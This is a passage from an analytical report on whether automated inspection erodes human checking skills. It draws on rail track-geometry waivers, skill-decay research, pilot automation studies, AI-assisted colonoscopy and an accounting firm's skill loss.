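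The derailment figures are encouraging but small. If the risk hadn't changed, 14 derailments would still split between two years at least as unevenly as 11 and 3 about 6% of the time. Traffic or maintenance spending may also have changed on those routes. More seriously, several railroads never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum, and CSX didn't try to. The pooled results therefore partly show what happens when a railroad adds machines and keeps its inspectors, which isn't what the railroads were asking to do.

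Both sides also quote percentages that aren't directly comparable. A spokesman for the trade group said in FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* that automated inspection had in some cases cut track geometry defects by 90%. The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division, says machines can detect only 26% of all track defects, according to Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). Both figures could be true, since the first covers only geometry defects and the second covers defects of every kind.

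MxV's own counts help explain the union's position. Before the trials, visual inspectors on those routes recorded 422 geometry defects and 10,645 other defects. In 2021, during the trials, they recorded 238 geometry defects and 14,831 others. Even before the trials, geometry defects made up less than 4% of what inspectors found. Between 60% and 80% of the other defects were in turnouts and similar trackwork that the machines can't inspect. But these counts leave out any geometry defects the inspectors missed, and they give a minor fault the same weight as one that could derail a train.

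The Reason Foundation takes the rise in other defects as a sign that machines and inspectors complement each other. Norfolk Southern (2025), commenting on the petition, cited FRA data showing that visual defects fell during its trial, which it also took as a good sign. Both may be right about their own routes. But the number of defects found depends on both the condition of the track and the quality of inspection, so a rise or fall doesn't show which of these changed unless we know how many defects were there to find.

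### A test against a ground survey

The Federal Railroad Administration's 2017 study compared human and automated inspection on about 11 miles of track in Virginia and 13 in Texas. On each stretch, four federal inspectors took turns riding in a hi-rail truck and pressed a button whenever they saw track that needed attention. A second truck measured the track's geometry in four runs. Four experts from the machine's supplier each reviewed one run and threw out the readings they thought were false. An independent consultant surveyed the track before the test, then spent two days on each stretch afterwards, checking what the inspectors and the machine had flagged and looking for anything they had missed.

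The table shows the average share of defective spots that each method found. The categories overlap, because a safety-critical spot also needs maintenance.

| Spots on the track | Machine and reviewer | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| All that needed maintenance | 14% | 39% |
| Those where geometry played a part | 36% | 46% |
| All that were safety-critical | 36% | 44% |
| Safety-critical, where geometry played a part | 50% | 44% |

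After allowing for false alarms, the analysts found that inspectors did reliably better in the first row and the machine did reliably better in the last. They found no reliable difference in the middle rows. The machine and its reviewers wrongly flagged 0.7% of the sound stretches of track, compared with 8% for the inspectors.

Inspectors also differed greatly from one another. In Texas, one found 83 of 131 spots that needed maintenance and another found 26. Highway bridge inspectors have shown similar variation. For *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001), the US Federal Highway Administration had 49 inspectors from 25 states examine the same test bridges and rate the condition of each part from 0 to 9. The study predicted that only 68% of such ratings would fall within one point of the average. It also concluded that even in-depth visual inspections were unlikely to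 reveal the specific defects that inspectors were looking for.

The track test was not entirely fair to the machine or the inspectors. The machine rode on a light truck, but a full-size railcar would have pressed harder on the track and exposed more movement. FRA encouraged the inspectors to stay in their truck, but they would normally get out to check suspicious spots and so avoid some of their false alarms. They also knew they were being studied, which may have made them more careful than usual.

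FRA declined to blame the misses on human error. False alarms delay trains, so a railroad may teach inspectors and data reviewers to avoid them, and raising fewer alarms usually means missing more defects. FRA added that a high miss rate may be acceptable if inspections are frequent and the track deteriorates slowly.

Its figures give a rough idea of how much inspection frequency matters. If each visit independently had a 44% chance of catching a safety-critical defect, a defect would escape a month of twice-weekly visits about 1% of the time (0.56⁸) and a month of weekly visits about 10% of the time (0.56⁴). Adding a monthly machine run that caught half of the geometry defects to the weekly visits would lower the 10% to 5% for those defects, but it would stay at 10% for faults the machine can't measure. These figures are probably too optimistic, because an inspector who overlooks a fault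 on one visit may overlook it again on the next.

### The dispute over fewer visits

Critics of the railroads' request mostly accept that the machines work. In a letter to FRA, a group of senators agreed that automated inspection is better at finding geometry defects, but objected to cutting visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month (U.S. Senate, 2025). The track workers' union wants more automated inspections and the same number of human ones. In their comments to FRA, the unions stressed what experienced inspectors notice at switches and questioned how well the machines had performed in the trials.

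The time allowed for repairs was also disputed. The railroads proposed up to 72 hours to deal with an ordinary defect that the machine found and 48 hours for a more serious one. Two members of Congress, Larsen and Titus (2025), pointed out that the existing rules require immediate action.

The railroads replied that inspectors who spend less time looking for geometry defects can concentrate on turnouts and other places where their judgement matters more. MxV's counts make this plausible, since most of the non-geometry defects were there. But the railroads would have to use the saved hours that way, and the waiver that FRA eventually granted does not require them to. Inspectors who go out half as often may also get less practice at spotting faults.

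### The waiver of December 2025

An advisory group of railroads, unions and other parties met 11 times to discuss the trials but failed to agree. FRA then granted part of the railroads' request on 5 December 2025. The waiver lasts five years, and any railroad that meets its conditions may use it.

A participating railroad may cut visual inspections from two a week to one, but it must run a geometry machine at least once a month over all main track and sidings on the lines it enrolls. Diverging routes and crossovers, which take trains from one track to another, are exempt from the monthly run. As a result, much of the trackwork that the machines inspect poorly gets fewer visual inspections and no guaranteed machine inspection.

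FRA sorts track into classes with different speed limits, and it defines defects by how far the track falls short of its class. An ordinary geometry defect would require trains to slow down by at least one class, and a "multiclass drop" defect by two or more. The railroad must have no more than 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 multiclass drop defects per 100 miles tested. The trade group had wanted two months' grace, but if the railroad exceeds either limit, it must return to normal visual inspections from the following week until the figures are back within range.

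A qualified person must review the machine's readings, and someone must then go to the track and measure every defect the reviewer validates. The railroad must protect trains from multiclass drop defects at once and from other defects within 24 hours. Both time limits start when the reviewer validates the reading, and the waiver requires only that the review be prompt.

Railroads choose how to group their lines when they calculate defect rates, so a group's good average can mask a poor stretch of track. FRA does warn them not to improve the figures artificially, for instance by imposing a temporary speed limit before an automated inspection and lifting it afterwards without making repairs.

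Union Pacific and BNSF began using the waiver in spring 2026, and CSX followed in July, according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure. CSX planned to cover more than 4,500 miles of track, largely with nine unattended boxcars. Norfolk Southern started in August. Four trains have derailed this year on its line just west of Altoona, Pennsylvania, two of them since the waiver took effect there. The company told the Altoona Mirror that it hadn't reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the machines only to supplement them. So those derailments aren't evidence of whether fewer human inspections are dangerous. For the same reason, if a railroad keeps its old inspection schedule, FRA won't accept its data as evidence that others can safely cut theirs.

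FRA plans to evaluate the results after the first year and decide whether to allow further cuts. Even the earliest users have less than a year of data.

### How many defects does the machine miss?

Checking every defect the machine flags reveals false alarms but not missed defects. Suppose the machine covers 1,000 miles and flags 20 defects, and inspectors visit all 20 and find that 18 are real. The railroad reports 1.8 defects per 100 miles, just inside the limit of 2.0. If the machine missed another 18 defects, the true rate was 3.6. A machine that becomes less sensitive will make the track look better, because only the defects it finds count toward the limit.

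A second inspector who covers the same track can help to estimate the misses. Suppose the machine finds 80 defects, people find 50, and 40 appear on both lists. If the 50 that people found are a fair sample of all the defects, the machine found 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its 80 finds are then about 80% of the total:

estimated total = 80 × 50 ÷ 40 = 100

| | People found it | People missed it |
|---|---|---|
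| **Machine found it** | 40 | 40 |
| **Machine missed it** | 10 | 10 (estimated) |

The machine misses an estimated 20% of defects, and human inspectors miss an estimated 50%. These estimates come from capture-recapture, a method biologists also use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They are rough because the inspectors found only 50 defects, and the 95% confidence interval for the machine's miss rate is about 11% to 33%.

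The estimate assumes that the two inspections are independent, meaning that the machine is no more likely to miss a defect that people missed than any other defect. But subtle defects are harder for both to find. If the track also held 50 subtle defects that neither could detect, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 150 and the machine would have missed 47% of them. The estimate also requires people to work without seeing the machine's results. If they used its list as a guide, 48 of their 50 finds might match it, and the machine's estimated miss rate would fall to 4% even though the machine had not improved.

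Both inspections must also be able to find the same types of defect. Suppose the ten defects that only people found were all loose bolts at turnouts. The machine would then have caught every geometry defect that people found and none of the loose bolts, so the 20% figure would be wrong for both types. A railroad should make a separate estimate for each type of defect, but it can't use this machine to make one for loose bolts.

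Participating railroads must report where each defect was found and whether a machine or a person found it, so FRA will have much of the data it needs. But these routine reports could make the machine seem to miss more defects than it does. If a crew repairs a defect the day after the machine finds it, an inspector who arrives three days later can't find it again, and the two lists of defects will overlap too little. A better trial would send the machine and an inspector over the same track on the same day, before any repairs.

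Any such trial needs people who still inspect track, because it compares their finds with the machine's. The waiver keeps human inspections at one a week, but if FRA later allows much longer gaps, inspectors will find fewer defects and the estimate will be less precise.

FRA can also run its own measuring vehicles over the same track and compare the results with the railroad's. Its fleet surveyed 222,461 miles in the first eleven months of 2025 (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025). An earlier programme summary lists 8,452 geometry exceptions in 188,146 miles, or about 4.5 per 100 miles (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024). That is more than twice the waiver's limit, although the fleet may survey different track and count exceptions differently. An FRA vehicle could reveal that a railroad's machine was measuring gauge incorrectly, but it would probably also miss a loose bolt, because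 it too measures geometry.

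## How quickly do checking skills fade, and which fade first?

A railroad that halves its visual inspections, or a depot that has stopped dipping its tanks, needs to know how long its workers will stay good at those checks. Psychologists have studied skill decay for more than a century, usually by teaching people a task, giving them no practice for days or months, and testing them again. These experiments clearly show that unused skills fade and that some fade faster than others, but how fast they fade is much less clear.

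### How much people lose over time

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results from about fifty studies, with 8,719 participants in all. They expressed the loss in each study as an effect size:

d = (average score after the gap − average score after training) ÷ standard deviation

A d of −1 means that the average score has fallen by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. If scores follow a normal distribution, about five out of six newly trained people would then do better than the average person does after the gap.

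| Time without practice | Number of results | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

The losses are large, but they increase over the first two weeks, shrink over the next two months and then increase again. The rows don't form a single forgetting curve, because each covers different people doing different tasks. Nearly nine in ten results come from laboratories. Half come from gaps of a week or less, and only three come from gaps of more than a year, the length that matters most at the depot.

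The paper's abstract gives the loss after a year as −1.4, slightly more than the table does, and its discussion describes this as performing at "less than 92%" of the earlier level. That description is misleading because a d of −1.4 means that about 92% of newly trained people would outperform the average person after the gap. It doesn't measure how much of the skill remains.

A newer meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), has far more data (1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports) and treats time as continuous instead of sorting it into bands. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, or about one standard deviation a year, and speed fell by 0.06 a month. People lost half of their gains from training after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. In a dissertation that also covers 457 sources, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention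 and Decay*, Tatel (2023) estimates that the whole gain from training disappears after one to two and a half years.

These figures apply only to skills that end in a physical movement. Tatel doesn't count reciting a procedure from memory or picking the right answer from a list. The estimates therefore apply better to dipping a tank than to judging whether a stock report looks odd. They also measure loss from the end of training, and a gauger who has done morning rounds for twenty years probably forgets more slowly than someone fresh from a course.

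Wang's 2010 meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, covered only research relevant to workplace training and found a smaller average loss, with a d of −0.38 across 111 effects. It found no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of time without practice. The average evidently depends a good deal on which studies are included. This literature gives a plant manager reason to worry about a year without practice, but it doesn't establish when the skill will be gone.

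Rigg, Gray and colleagues (1982) wrote that researchers had seen skill at unpractised procedures decline in groups as different as chemical operators in industrial plants, astronauts and Army riflemen, and that for many tasks the decline became significant within a few weeks.

Effect sizes also don't show whether people can still do the job to an acceptable standard. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after first qualifying. Most of the students had probably kept some of the skill, but not enough to pass.

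### Which tasks fade faster

Arthur and colleagues also found that performance fell by an average of 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks, which need strength or coordination, and by 1.15 on cognitive tasks, which need problem solving and decisions. The gap was wider between tasks scored for speed (0.32) and those scored for accuracy (1.00), although only 637 people took part in the speed studies. Checking is mostly cognitive and is only useful if it is accurate, so it falls in the category with the larger loss in both comparisons.

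The averages mix gaps in practice of every length, so one kind of task may look more fragile partly because participants went longer without practising it. Tasks with a fixed sequence and a clear end, such as a pilot's preflight check, held up better (−0.71) than continuous or open-ended ones such as problem solving (−1.04), although previous reviews had concluded the opposite.

Skill loss also seemed to depend on the test setting. People lost 0.94 standard deviations when researchers tested them in the same place and manner as before, and 2.07 when something had changed. The second figure is based on only four results, so its size is unreliable, but a similar effect would be a problem at a depot, where a gauger who learned on quiet mornings might have to use the skill at night, in the rain, with tankers waiting for the answer.

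### What airline pilots keep and lose

Airline pilots are more like the people who supervise automated plants than laboratory volunteers are, because they keep working while the automation does what they once did by hand. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, including 13 in the previous week. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer.

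The pilots' control of the aircraft had held up fairly well. When they flew an arrival with both aids off, they strayed from the assigned course in one of 48 cases, the assigned speed in seven and the assigned altitude in five. With the autopilot on, those numbers were zero, four and one.

The pilots did worse at navigating without the computer. They still knew how to work the equipment, since all but one could tune a beacon and all but one could fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four of the 16 didn't set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and three descended below the published minimum. Six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

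In the last part of the experiment, the researchers made instruments fail and secretly disabled the system that would have warned of it. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots reacted in each way.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
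| Pilot's heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

This test is closer to an audit than most tests of skill decay, because the pilots had to work out that a reading was false. Nearly all of them noticed, but fewer looked for independent evidence, even though a working altimeter and heading indicator were visible across the cockpit. All five pilots who didn't check the second altimeter left their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked it. People at THORP also had evidence of a fault in front of them and didn't act on it.

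Casner and colleagues can't prove that these pilots had once been better, because they had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group that had kept up its manual practice. Decay is the likelier explanation, though, since all 16 pilots recalled thorough early training in radio navigation and 13 recalled thorough early training in dealing with puzzling instrument readings. Yet those who sometimes practised puzzling readings in their airline's refresher training did no better with the faults than the others. The researchers suspect this is because such training repeats a few familiar failures.

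### Recent practice matters more than experience

Control skills fade too, and the loss shows when the test is demanding enough. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. With one engine dead and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, they had to follow the landing beam down through cloud and then climb away. Examiners rated 22% of them tolerable but weaker than the airline wanted.

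Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held a steadier airspeed. The number of approaches ranged from none to ten, and its correlation with variation in airspeed was −0.44 after allowing for total flying hours. Recent practice therefore accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots on this measure. Total flying hours had no significant relationship with performance.

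Ebbatson tested 74 measures of flying, so about four would be expected to look significant by chance. Twelve did, all in the same direction, which is unlikely to be luck. A stronger objection is that pilots choose how often to fly by hand, and those who are good at it may do it more often. However, the pilots took the test straight after a two-day licence check, which may have hidden some of the decay by refreshing the skills of those who had let them slide.

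Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) is less open to the objection about choice. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, both captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets, on a similar approach flown by hand. Long-haul crews make only a few flights a month, so their rosters limit their practice whether or not they like hand-flying. They flew less accurately than short-haul crews, and fleet type predicted performance better than any other factor. Recent practice predicted performance much better than total experience or years since flight school. Long-haul and short-haul pilots may differ in other ways, but this result and Ebbatson's support each other. Both give regulators a reason to require a minimum amount of recent practice instead of counting years of service.

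Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010) found that airline pilots fell below the standard for their own licence in basic instrument flying. Casner and colleagues found that control skills stay mostly intact, but they used a different standard, counting only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying more than 300 feet from an altitude. A pilot can be noticeably rough on the controls and still stay within that limit.

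### Why control outlasts diagnosis

An older experiment suggests that pilots' control skills can last for months without any practice. As Casner and colleagues recount, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency and then stopped them flying for four months. Afterwards, the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of which steps they had done and recognising abnormal situations.

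Part of the reason is probably how much practice each skill gets. A pilot makes hundreds of small corrections on a single approach and sees the effect of each one almost at once. With enough practice, the movements need little conscious thought. Arthur and colleagues cite earlier research in which overlearning, or practice beyond the point of first success, slowed decay. Diagnosis offers fewer chances to overlearn. A blocked airspeed sensor may come up once in a career, and the next fault will look different. The pilot has to remember what each instrument depends on and reason from there. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve such knowledge easily only if they use it often.

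How much a skill fades may also depend on what people do while the automation works. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer navigated, compared with 5% when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered most made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots who mentally follow the computer's work get some practice from it, while the rest let the skill lapse. With 16 pilots and no control over whose minds wandered, they can't rule out that some pilots were simply more attentive in everything they did.

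Arthur and colleagues found that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones, but they excluded studies in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the gap, because they regarded that as practice. Mental rehearsal helps cognitive tasks more than physical ones. The finding therefore applies to people who have stopped thinking about the work. It may not apply to a retired gauger who still estimates the stock every morning out of habit.

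If the depot follows the same pattern, its two gaugers will remember longest how to lower a tape and find the wet mark. They will sooner forget how to correct for temperature, and perhaps soonest of all how to tell which readings are odd enough to repeat. A manager who watched them climb a tank and handle the tape with confidence could therefore be falsely reassured, because that part of the skill lasts longest.

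### Colonoscopy after the arrival of AI

The best-known evidence that an AI system can weaken unaided checking comes from medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at several centres who perform colonoscopies, passing a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI to help find adenomas, but doctors still did some examinations without it. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

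*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the criticism that the study drew in the journal that published it. Only 19 doctors took part, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. As with the railroads' defect counts, a fall in the number found doesn't by itself show that the inspection got worse. If 40% of patients had adenomas in both periods, the doctors' miss rate would have risen from 29% to 44%. But if the share of patients with adenomas had fallen from 40% to 31.5%, the study's figures would fit a constant miss rate of 29%.

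The critics also pointed out that the study didn't report withdrawal times, meaning how long the doctors spent looking as they drew the camera back out. Doctors who hurried would find less without having lost any skill. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths, showed no significant decline, which Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with real skill loss. This weakens the case for skill loss, though with 19 doctors a modest decline could easily fail to reach significance.

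An earlier randomised trial found that this type of AI didn't improve detection. If so, it is a little puzzling that doctors came to depend on it. But a doctor who expects the software to point things out may search less carefully, even if the software doesn't help.

That possibility makes it harder to separate skill decay from automation bias. In the depot trial with the covered screen, staff who have only been deferring to the software measure well as soon as they can't see it. The doctors had no AI to defer to in these examinations, and they still found less. That is evidence against simple deference, but not necessarily evidence of lost skill, since a habit of looking less carefully could persist for a while after the AI is gone. In September 2026 Gan and Gan still considered the cause open, listing changes in effort and in the mix of patients as alternatives to a loss of skill.

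The study matters for infrastructure because it measured how well experienced people search a real object for faults on their own after software has begun to share the search. An inspector looking for cracked rails beside a track geometry machine is in much the same position. Few studies of pilots or plant operators have compared people's unaided performance in their real work before and after automation.

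The doctors' situation differs from the gaugers' in several ways. The doctors never stopped doing colonoscopies, whereas the gaugers stopped dipping tanks, so the gaugers' skills could have faded more. Doctors also find adenomas in more than a fifth of examinations, which gives them regular practice at recognising them, while a worker might dip tanks for years before finding a faulty gauge. And the doctors were searching for growths, not checking whether the AI had been right.

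### Newcomers who learn with an automated aid

The depot's younger staff have no skill to lose, but it's unclear whether they can learn the work at all once the software does it. Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment on this in 2026 with people learning to use a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Gan and Gan report that the experiment showed AI help can affect what people learn, and that the outcome depended on how they used it. They caution that the experiment was about acquiring a skill and doesn't provide an estimate of how a checking skill deteriorates over the years.

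Research on older tools has mixed results. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They also cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. The difference may be that pupils with calculators usually still have to decide which calculation to do, while drivers following directions have little to decide. If so, software that produces a finished stock report is more like satellite navigation than a calculator.

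In *AI as Teammate*, an article about medical training, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) use "deskilling" only for the loss of skills through disuse. They call the failure to learn a skill in the first place "never-skilling", and learning a faulty skill that looks like the real one "mis-skilling". For example, a trainee at the depot who glances at the screen before reading the tape could learn to find the wet mark wherever the screen shows it. Her readings would match the software's almost perfectly, and her supervisor might take this as a sign that she has learned the job.

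### The skill that few studies test

Almost all of this research tests whether people can still do a task that a machine has taken over, not whether they can audit the machine. Casner's instrument failures come closest, but those pilots met three faults within a few hours in a simulator, where most people would expect something to go wrong. Nobody reading the gauge on Tank 4 has a reason to expect a fault. Gan and Gan conclude that none of the evidence from medicine and aviation isolates the effect of a change in practice on people's later ability to detect errors on their own.

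The studies also count what people find or get wrong in doing the task, but seldom count false alarms. A fading skill can increase both missed faults and false alarms. Suppose a gauger at the depot dips a tank and reports the gauge as faulty if the tape and the screen differ by more than 10 mm. The table shows what happens as the standard deviation of his own measurement error grows from 3 mm to 10 mm, and what happens if he then becomes more cautious about reporting.

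| Gauger's own error | Reports a difference above | False alarms on a sound gauge | Misses of a 20 mm fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 10 mm | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
| 10 mm | 10 mm | 32% | 16% |
| 10 mm | 20 mm | 5% | 50% |

The gauger in the second row still catches most faults, so he would score fairly well in a study that counted only the faults he found. But if he dipped one tank a day that had no fault, he would wrongly report one about every third day. His manager would probably tell him to be surer before reporting a fault, and he would then miss half of them, like the gauger in the third row.

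## Why do organisations let checking skills run down?

A manager could prevent much of this loss by having the gaugers dip a tank every week, at the cost of a few hours' pay. An organisation may still let the skill lapse, sometimes without anyone deciding that it should. Researchers studied one such case at an accounting firm, which discovered what it had lost only when it withdrew the software that had been doing the work.

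### What happened at the accounting firm

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues call the firm AccComp to protect its identity. AccComp is based in Northern Europe, has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books of other companies, including energy companies with complicated accounts.

Part of the work is fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how buildings, vehicles and machines lose value over time. In AccComp's country, a company may write off an asset at different rates in its accounts and on its tax return. Suppose that in the first year a company writes off €10,000 of a €100,000 machine in its accounts and €25,000 on its tax return. The accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and carry it forward. Otherwise, the mismatch can grow for years and become hard to trace. The official rules give little practical guidance, so accountants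 learn mostly by doing the work.

AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialised program. After that, they entered the purchase prices and chose the depreciation methods, and the program calculated the differences and produced a report laid out like the tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office might ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed.

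The program worked well for seven years. In 2015 senior managers decided to replace both it and the firm's main accounting system with a single system for everything. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. Experienced accountants found they could no longer do the work with confidence.

Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets didn't match. The accountants hadn't recorded the depreciation differences because they hadn't realised that the old program did it for them. AccComp had to call in the program's vendor to trace the errors and correct the reports. The accountant who knew the program best had already left, unhappy with the decision to drop it.

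The head of the unit knew fixed-asset accounting well and was surprised by how little her staff remembered. When she asked one accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

### Why nobody noticed

The researchers found the problem by accident. In November 2016 they interviewed 13 people at AccComp about automation in general, and three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling without the program. The researchers returned several times until September 2020, holding 25 interviews in all with 16 people, including two at the vendor and one at the national association of accounting firms. They avoided the term "skill erosion" until an interviewee raised the idea, which made them less likely to lead people to that answer.

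Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill with feedback loops. Accountants can lighten the burden of fixed-asset accounting by practising until the work becomes quick, which takes years, or by handing it to software, which helps at once. Those who hand it over practise less and become less skilled. The task then looks even harder to do by hand, so they have more reason to rely on the software.

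In this account, reliance leads to loss of skill through complacency, where people assume all is well without looking. The accountants stopped following how the program reached its figures. They also stopped keeping up with the law, and one recalled tuning out during training because the program already took care of the rules. They stopped checking the reports before sending them to the tax office, though they were still legally responsible for them. When the office had questions, one accountant pasted in the program's suggested answers.

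A second loop involved the managers. The program freed the accountants for other work and caused no visible errors, so managers saw no reason to spend time on training. They appointed one accountant to attend outside courses and teach the others, but they only encouraged the rest of the staff to take such courses, and nobody tested their knowledge. When that accountant left, the firm lost much of its remaining knowledge.

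Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes a similar mistake called "capability masking", in which managers see software produce good work and conclude that it has replaced the ability people used to supply. The essay draws mostly on research about software development and offers no new data, but the description fits AccComp well.

The program's reliability also removed the signals that might have warned people. Before 2008, when the accountants made mistakes, the tax office asked about them and the accountants had to work out the answers. Once the program eliminated most errors, the questions almost stopped. Everyone involved saw this as an improvement, and in most ways it was, but the accountants had lost a regular test of their knowledge.

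The program could also explain its calculations, but explanations only help to maintain a skill if people have a reason to read them, and the accountants rarely asked for one. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think this feature may even have increased the accountants' reliance on the program, because it reassured them that they could look up an explanation if they needed to.

### How the firm recovered

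The accountants rebuilt the skill partly by studying the software that had replaced it. They could still open old client accounts in an offline version of the program, and they used its spreadsheets to work out how it had calculated depreciation. They read the program's manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. AccComp ran workshops on practice cases and sent staff on outside courses, which it now made compulsory. It also had the accountants write their own manuals.

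By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to drop the program, their skills were clearly improving. The firm then began automating some of the repetitive work again, but it expected everyone on each team to understand the work and not leave the hard questions to the team leader.

This recovery depended on old records that still existed, a head of unit who knew the subject, and vendor consultants who could fix the most urgent errors. Another organisation might not have these. The accountants could also take their time over a spreadsheet, whereas a grid operator might have only minutes.

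### What a single case can show

Only four of the people interviewed had lost the skill themselves, and nobody had tested them before or after the program arrived. The researchers relied on what people remembered, sometimes years later. Some of the accountants had joined at about the time the firm introduced the program and had never learned the finer points, so the case mixes forgetting with never having learned. It also can't show how fast the skill decays. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same firm, says that AccComp used the program for over a decade, not seven years.

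The feedback loops are an interpretation of the interviews. The researchers adapted them from "shifting the burden", a standard template in management theory, after trying several other models. Professional accountants later found the loops understandable and useful, but this doesn't show that complacency caused the loss.

AccComp is also not an infrastructure operator, and its accountants failed to take over the work after everyone knew the program was gone. The case doesn't show directly whether they would have caught an error while the program was still running, although they were unlikely to catch many because they sent off reports unread.

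### Why a careful manager might also cut practice

Complacency may be only part of the explanation. In a model that Gan and Gan published in September 2026, managers know that skills fade and count the full cost of every missed error, but they still choose to keep less skill when the automated checker improves.

The model treats checking as a matter of collecting evidence. Some evidence is available to anyone, some comes from human skill and some comes from the automated checker, and the three add up:

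total evidence = 0.25 + human skill + automated checker

The square root of this total measures how well the checkers, human and automated together, can tell a faulty item from a sound one. Psychologists call it d′ ("d-prime"). If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5% of sound items, then

share of errors detected = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets.

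Gan and Gan compare organisations that differ only in their automated checker. After a long spell without interruptions, the organisation with the weakest checker, which adds 2.25 units of evidence, keeps 5.12 units of human skill. The one with the strongest checker, which adds 16 units of evidence, keeps only 0.48. The table shows what each level of skill is worth. The 53% and 99.9% come from putting the other combinations of skill and checker into the formula.

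| Human skill | Weak checker working | Strong checker working | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 53% | 99.3% | 21.5% |
| 5.12 | 86.8% | 99.9% | 75.0% |

The extra skill raises detection by about 34 percentage points with the weak checker, but by less than one point with the strong checker, which leaves hardly any errors to catch. A manager who has to pay for practice every week will buy much less of it when the checker is strong. As a result, the organisation with the strong checker detects 99.3% of errors in normal running, but only 21.5% when the checker first stops. In the organisation with the weak checker, detection falls from 86.8% to 75.0%.

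Extra skill would be very valuable during an interruption, but in the model a working checker has only a 3% chance of being down in the next period, so an average working spell lasts about 33 periods. Skill fades by 15% a period, so less than 1% of what a manager buys today would remain after 33 periods. The organisation has to keep paying for practice between interruptions to have the skill when it needs it.

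Cutting back can also be the right choice overall. Over a long history, including interruptions, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors and the other misses 15.0%. The organisation with the strong checker does worse only while its checker is down, when it misses 41.3% of errors compared with 23.0% for the other. It starts training people as soon as the checker stops, and after ten periods it detects 71.5% of errors, about six percentage points less than the other.

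### What the result depends on

Gan and Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from any real organisation. A "period" could be a week or a year. The direction of the effect holds more generally than its size, but it also depends on several assumptions.

The most important assumption is that human skill and the automated checker can substitute for each other. This fails if a better machine makes an expert more useful. For example, a track geometry machine might produce detailed charts that only an experienced reviewer can interpret, so a railroad that bought one would have more reason to keep such reviewers. The assumption also fails if people matter only when the machine has stopped. In that case, a better machine would not by itself reduce the value of their skill, since they add nothing while it works.

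The result can also reverse when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms, below about 2.3%, and detects fewer than half of the errors. Each extra piece of evidence is then worth more than the last, so a somewhat better checker can raise the value of human skill. But the original result returns once the checker can detect at least half of the errors without expert help.

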